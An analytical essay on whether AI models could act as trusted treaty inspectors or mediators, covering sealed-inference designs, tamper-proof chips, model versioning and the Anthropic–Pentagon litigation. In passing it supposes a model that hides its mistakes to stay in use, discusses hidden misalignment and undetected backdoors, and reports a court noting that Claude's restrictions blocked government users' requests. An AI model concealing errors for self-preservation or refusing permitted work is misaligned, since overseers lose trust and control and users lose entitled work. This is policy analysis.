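There is much less evidence on whether people in conflict trust an AI mediator more or less than a human one. Hale and Gratch did not report a measure of trust, and told the sellers only afterwards that other participants had been AI. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a study that included questions about trust. Its 38 students prepared for a simulated quarrel between roommates by talking with an AI or a human mediator for eight to ten minutes. With 20 students in one group and 18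 in the other, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference. It also tested for before-and-after changes in each group separately, so those tests cannot show which mediator the students trusted more.

Students and online sellers are a poor guide to governments because, unlike them, governments have intelligence services to warn that a mediator might be working for the other side.

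### Whether a new version inherits the record

A new inspector at the nuclear agency inherits some of the agency's record because its laboratories, rules and supervisors stay the same. A new AI model may have the same maker and much of the same training as its predecessor, but small changes can have large effects. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7 per cent on Kelly and colleagues' strictest test of consistency, and Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 per cent. A government relying on the older model's score would have underestimated the newer model's by 24 points.

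Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one argument that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. It also lists the possibility of sudden changes with scale among its limitations. The argument is reasonable if earlier models behaved well because of how the company trained them. It is much weaker if, as METR mostly thought, they did little harm because they weren't capable enough, since a more capable successor wouldn't have that limit.

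Adversaries could reasonably treat an AI system's successor as a new candidate, while counting the earlier system's good record in its favor. They could run the successor on every case its predecessor had handled and examine the answers that differed, which would be far quicker than retesting a human inspector. They would also need new cases, because developers might have trained the successor on the old ones.

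The alternative is to keep the tested version for the life of the treaty. The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna worked under the 1987 missile treaty for thirteen years, and a model frozen for that long would be badly out of date. Each side would also have had years to look for the model's weak points, using newer AI.

### Who would lose a reputation

A human mediator's reputation can discourage lying because a mediator caught in a lie could lose income and a career, which an AI model doesn't have. The model's owner could withdraw it after a lie, but that threat would deter only a model that had acquired a goal of staying in use. Such a model would also have a reason to hide its mistakes.

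The maker does have something to lose. In October 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended the company's record against a critic, Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the exchange. Amodei cited delaying a model, clashing with the US military, supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China, all of which had lost the company money or influence. Calvin cited the company's decision to drop a promise to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough. He also cited a letter telling Congress that the hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", which Anthropic later walked back.

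Sacrifices are better evidence of a company's character than promises, but adversaries may interpret them differently. Refusing Chinese customers might show officials in Washington that Anthropic will give up money for its principles. Officials in Beijing might agree, and still conclude that those principles favour the United States. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind is a private company.

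A large AI company would have much more business at risk than any individual diplomat. That would give it a strong reason to be honest if customers would leave after learning it had cheated, but they might not. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. A company's American customers might be just as forgiving if it had secretly helped their own government, and if the talks were confidential, they might never find out.

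An international body could run the system, publish its failures and keep its own reputation as the models changed. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary trial for the Biological Weapons Convention that would use only public information and the reports states already submit. Human analysts would follow up anything the system flagged. The trial would test the system on real declarations by governments, some of which might try to mislead it, while its mistakes would still do fairly little harm.

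## Whether reciprocity, narrow mandates, secrecy and accountability can be built into AI

Adversaries rarely relied on an inspector's reputation alone. They also limited what inspectors could see and report, and kept the power to expel them. Such rules matter even more for an AI system whose record consists mostly of tests. Engineers can build some of these rules into software or chips, which may make them harder for an AI system to break than they were for a human inspector.

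| Source of trust | With people | Closest AI design | What it secures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Each side inspects the other and can expel its inspectors | Both run one system on each other, or each runs its own | Both sides face a similar check | Only governments can retaliate |
| Narrow mandate | Written limits on where inspectors go and what they ask | A fixed question with a short list of permitted answers | The system can report nothing else | Whether the data is true and complete |
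| Secrecy | A promise not to tell | Erasing the system's memory after it answers | Nobody can get the data out of it later | Nobody can check its reasoning later either |
| Accountability | Refusing, recalling or prosecuting an inspector | A person or body that answers for the system | Someone whom states can remove | How that person can check the system's work |

### One system for both sides, or one each

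Two governments could agree on a single model, freeze it and run identical copies on each other's records. Both would then face the same standard, but the arrangement would still favour the country that built the model, because its engineers would know more about where it makes mistakes.

Each government could instead send its own system, much as the Americans and Soviets sent their own inspectors. Each would have less reason to doubt the answers, but the host would have to let a rival's software read its secrets. The country with the better AI would also learn more. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a technique that might narrow this gap. A leading country could let a rival run its best model in private, on protected chips that stop the rival from copying or altering it. However, the rival might not trust the leader's own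 model to inspect the leader.

Neither design includes the threat of withdrawal, which made reciprocity effective. When a host expels inspectors, the inspectors' government loses information it wanted, but an AI system loses nothing if a host shuts it out. Only the governments can decide whether to protest a violation, whether to exclude the other side's system in return, and when to let it back in.

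Two states could automate part of this reciprocity. Petrie and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless their owners install an update every few months, and each state could hold a veto over the other's updates. Blocking an update would be a much harsher threat than sending thirty inspectors home, since it could shut down a country's data centres. An automatic shutdown would also leave no time for the kind of bargaining that settled the X-ray dispute at Votkinsk. And no design can make a government value what it stands to lose, which was the problem when Russia suspended New START.

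### Asking a model instead of an inspector

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how two millionaires could find out who was richer without either disclosing their wealth. Cryptographers can now keep each party's information private in many exact calculations. They can't do this for a question such as whether a company's records look honest, because nobody can write that as a formula. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving such questions to an AI model, which would act as a trusted third party.

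The parties first agree on a model, the exact wording of the question, the data the model may read and the answers it may give. For the millionaires, the data would be two whole numbers and the only permitted answers would be "first" and "second". Each party then puts its data into a sealed environment, where the model works out the answer. A filter releases the answer only if it is on the agreed list. The environment then resets, so the model keeps nothing from the case.

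This builds a narrow mandate and a promise of secrecy into the machine itself. Red Cross staff remember what they see in a prison, so the organisation needs legal protection to keep them from being made to testify. Neither a court nor a spy could recover anything from a machine whose memory is empty.

The design requires that the model carry no memory from one case to the next, that data move only along routes everyone can verify, and that the model be both capable and trustworthy. Shumailov and colleagues concede that engineers can so far meet these requirements only partly. They imagine an extreme version in which the model has its own chip, which the parties would X-ray, compare with the blueprints and run inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

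Ordinary hardware can already provide some secrecy through a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that seals a program off even from the machine's owner. But an attacker may still learn something from how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses. In early 2025, the versions in leading AI chips also did not protect data in memory.

The answer may also be wrong, because this method depends on how well the model behaves, whereas cryptographic methods come with mathematical proofs. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, to check whether every pair of linked points in a network had different colours. It was right only 35 per cent of the time, although it did better when it wrote a program to do the checking. Today's models are far more capable, but it still makes sense to leave the arithmetic to an ordinary program and use the model for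 reading.

Both sides can fully confirm that the right model is running only if they can examine it, but a state with a full copy could test false records on it before submitting them. Shumailov and colleagues suggest having a neutral host that all the participants trust run the machine, but finding a party that adversaries trust is part of the original problem. The participants would also have to agree on who owned the system, since an owner could sell or withdraw it.

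### A data-centre inspection, step by step

In one of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores private data safely. An AI model reads the company's code and can answer only "YES" or "NO", so the regulator never sees the code. A treaty on AI could use the same method.

Suppose two states have agreed that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations without telling the other. A data centre has 50,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Its operator declares two 60-day training jobs, one using 20,000 chips and about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the other using 30,000 chips and about 6.2 × 10²⁵. Each job is within the limit, but together they come to 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, just over it. The inspecting state wants to know whether the operator declared a single training run as two.

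1. The governments agree on the model, the question, the records it will read and three permitted answers: "compliant", "not compliant" and "cannot tell".
2. Technicians from both countries check the machine and install it inside the data centre, with no connection to any network.
3. The operator loads the code, job logs, network traffic and electricity records. An ordinary program adds up the computing, and the model looks for signs that the two jobs were training the same model.
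4. A separate device passes one of the three answers to both governments.
5. The technicians cut the power, which clears the machine's memory.

The inspecting state learns whether its rival kept the agreement without seeing any of the rival's code. A human expert could make the same judgement, but would leave knowing how the rival trains its models.

Step 3 is the weakest point because the operator supplies the records. The operator could load false logs or do the forbidden training in another building. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the same problem in Iraq before 1991.

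A series of short answers can also reveal a precise figure. The inspecting state could ask "Are there more than 500,000 chips?" and keep halving the range, which would find the exact number among a million possibilities in 20 questions. The treaty would therefore have to limit how many questions each side could ask, much as the nuclear agency's rules limit inspectors' working days.

Mistakes would be hard to correct. If the system wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest data centres, 20 inspections a year would carry a 33 per cent chance of at least one false accusation. The accused state could not question the system about its finding, because the technicians would have cleared the system's memory. The operator could keep a sealed copy of the records while both governments held a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the copy. A second team could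 then repeat the inspection, but only if the operator agreed to open the copy, which would put the secrets in it at risk again.

### Bargaining in a sealed environment

Mediators also have to protect secrets. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studies a commercial version of this problem. An inventor can't sell an idea without describing it, but an investor who has heard the description may use it without paying. In the paper's design, each side gives its information to an AI agent, and the two agents bargain inside sealed hardware. If both accept a deal, the hardware releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either refuses, the hardware deletes the session. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), a later paper on the same design, points out that the inventor's best choice is then to tell their agent everything.

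Two governments could use something similar to tell their agents the least they would accept. If the talks failed, neither would learn how far the other had been prepared to go. There would also be no minutes for a go-between to hand over, the way Johan Jørgen Holst handed over his notes on Yasser Arafat.

A program could also end talks that might still succeed. The mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model has to do this, and a human would find it very hard. But the governments could start a second session an hour later, and if they expected to, the threat of ending the talks would lose its force.

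Stephenson and colleagues accept that sealed hardware is not perfectly secure. They suggest splitting a secret among machines from several suppliers, so that a certain number of suppliers would have to collude to read it. Suppose three would have to collude, each supplier has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, and the penalty is $1 billion. By their formula, the machines could safely hold a secret worth up to about $2.9 billion.

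That may be enough for most inventions. It is less reassuring for military secrets, because a supplier that opened a rival's files for its own government might face no penalty, and the formula would then give a safe value of zero.

### Chips that report on themselves

Petrie and colleagues write that finding or creating an inspector that the major powers would trust with this job would be "extremely difficult" in the current international system. Their alternative is to make the chips themselves the trusted third party. They call the devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned their study of the idea.

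Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, without giving the exact figure. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would wipe the secret key it uses for signing and could also destroy the chip. The design would be public so that every country could examine it. The processor could also enforce rules set by the chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between.

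In the data-centre example, flexHEGs would make the logs much harder to falsify, because the chips would produce them. They could also show whether the two jobs had exchanged data. Something would still have to judge whether any exchange amounted to joint training, so the inspecting state might want both the chips and a sealed model to interpret their records.

FlexHEGs could provide no evidence about training on chips that lacked them. Petrie and colleagues also warn that early versions may be less secure, and that every party would have to trust how the factories make and ship the devices. States might therefore want human inspectors again, this time at the factories.

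### Who answers for an AI inspector

A state can refuse a human inspector or request their recall, and the inspector's own government can prosecute serious misconduct. When Iran barred some inspectors in 2023, others carried on. A state could also reject an AI system, but if every inspection used the same model, rejecting it would end them all. A treaty could avoid this by approving several models from different countries and letting each state reject some of them.

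There is no equivalent of prosecution for an AI model, because it has no money or freedom to lose. States could instead hold its maker responsible, since the maker decides how to train it. But every maker is subject to some government, which could cause trouble, as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests.

Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon, which had given the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use a law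 that could force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and in March he formally designated it a risk under two laws. A Pentagon memo warned of having to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

On 27 August the California court ruled against one of the designations, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Nobody disputed that the company could not alter Claude or shut it down once the military had installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before using it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it argued that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models.

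A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

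The majority did not think the law required bad intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that criticises the ruling, quotes the majority's test as "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress meant the law for saboteurs who use deception.

According to Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

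The two rulings concern different laws, and both courts could be right about the technology. Anthropic could not access Claude after delivery, but it had already shaped how Claude would behave. Freezing a model while a treaty is in force would stop the maker from changing it, but would not undo choices made during training, which could include adding a backdoor that testers missed.

The case was about military use, and a government may need less trust in a model that only answers "compliant" or "not compliant". But if the Pentagon could come to distrust an American company that it had vetted for 18 months, China would probably want more than that company's assurances. Chinese officials might also notice that Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate. They could take its refusal as a sign of independence, but Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business,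 and few companies would accept such a loss to stay independent.

An international body would be easier for both sides to hold responsible. Its head could sign each finding and lose the job over a bad one. But the sealed design hides the data from that official too, so the official would be answering for a result nobody had checked. The body could partly solve this by running invented records, some with planted violations, through the same machine before and after each inspection. That would show how often the system was wrong without exposing any state's secrets. The official could then fairly answer for the error rate, but still could not explain a particular finding to the accused country.

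### Human inspectors and places they cannot go

Human inspectors can notice things that nobody thought to ask about. In June 1991, inspectors in Iraq photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment, which a system that could only judge a set of documents would have missed. People can also defend a finding in public, as Mohamed ElBaradei did over the Niger letters. If a finding might help start a war, a person should have to decide whether the evidence is good enough and take questions about it afterwards.

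Inspectors can't forget what they have seen, so states exclude them from some places. A sealed AI system might be able to look under the covers that hid warheads from New START inspectors and report only whether each object was a warhead.

Access like that could save some of the agreements that fail in Coe and Vaynman's model because a useful inspection would be too dangerous for the host. Suppose a cheating state would gain 50 points from arming but lose 100 if exposed. To deter it, the other side needs at least a 50 per cent chance of exposing it. A secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of revealing itself by succeeding. If human inspectors, limited to places where they could do no harm, would catch 30 per cent of the remaining cases, the total chance of exposure is 37 per cent and the deal fails. If a sealed system could safely see enough to catch 70 per cent of them, the total rises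 to 73 per cent and the deal holds.

These two arguments concern different parts of the work. People could choose the sites, question officials and decide how to respond to a finding, while the sealed system examined only the objects or records that the host would never let people see.

Iran would be a hard test of this arrangement, because it fears that anyone who learns where its highly enriched uranium is will help to bomb it. A sealed system could in principle confirm the amount of uranium without disclosing its location, but someone would have to install the instruments and make sure they were measuring uranium, and Iran would have to let that person see where the uranium was.
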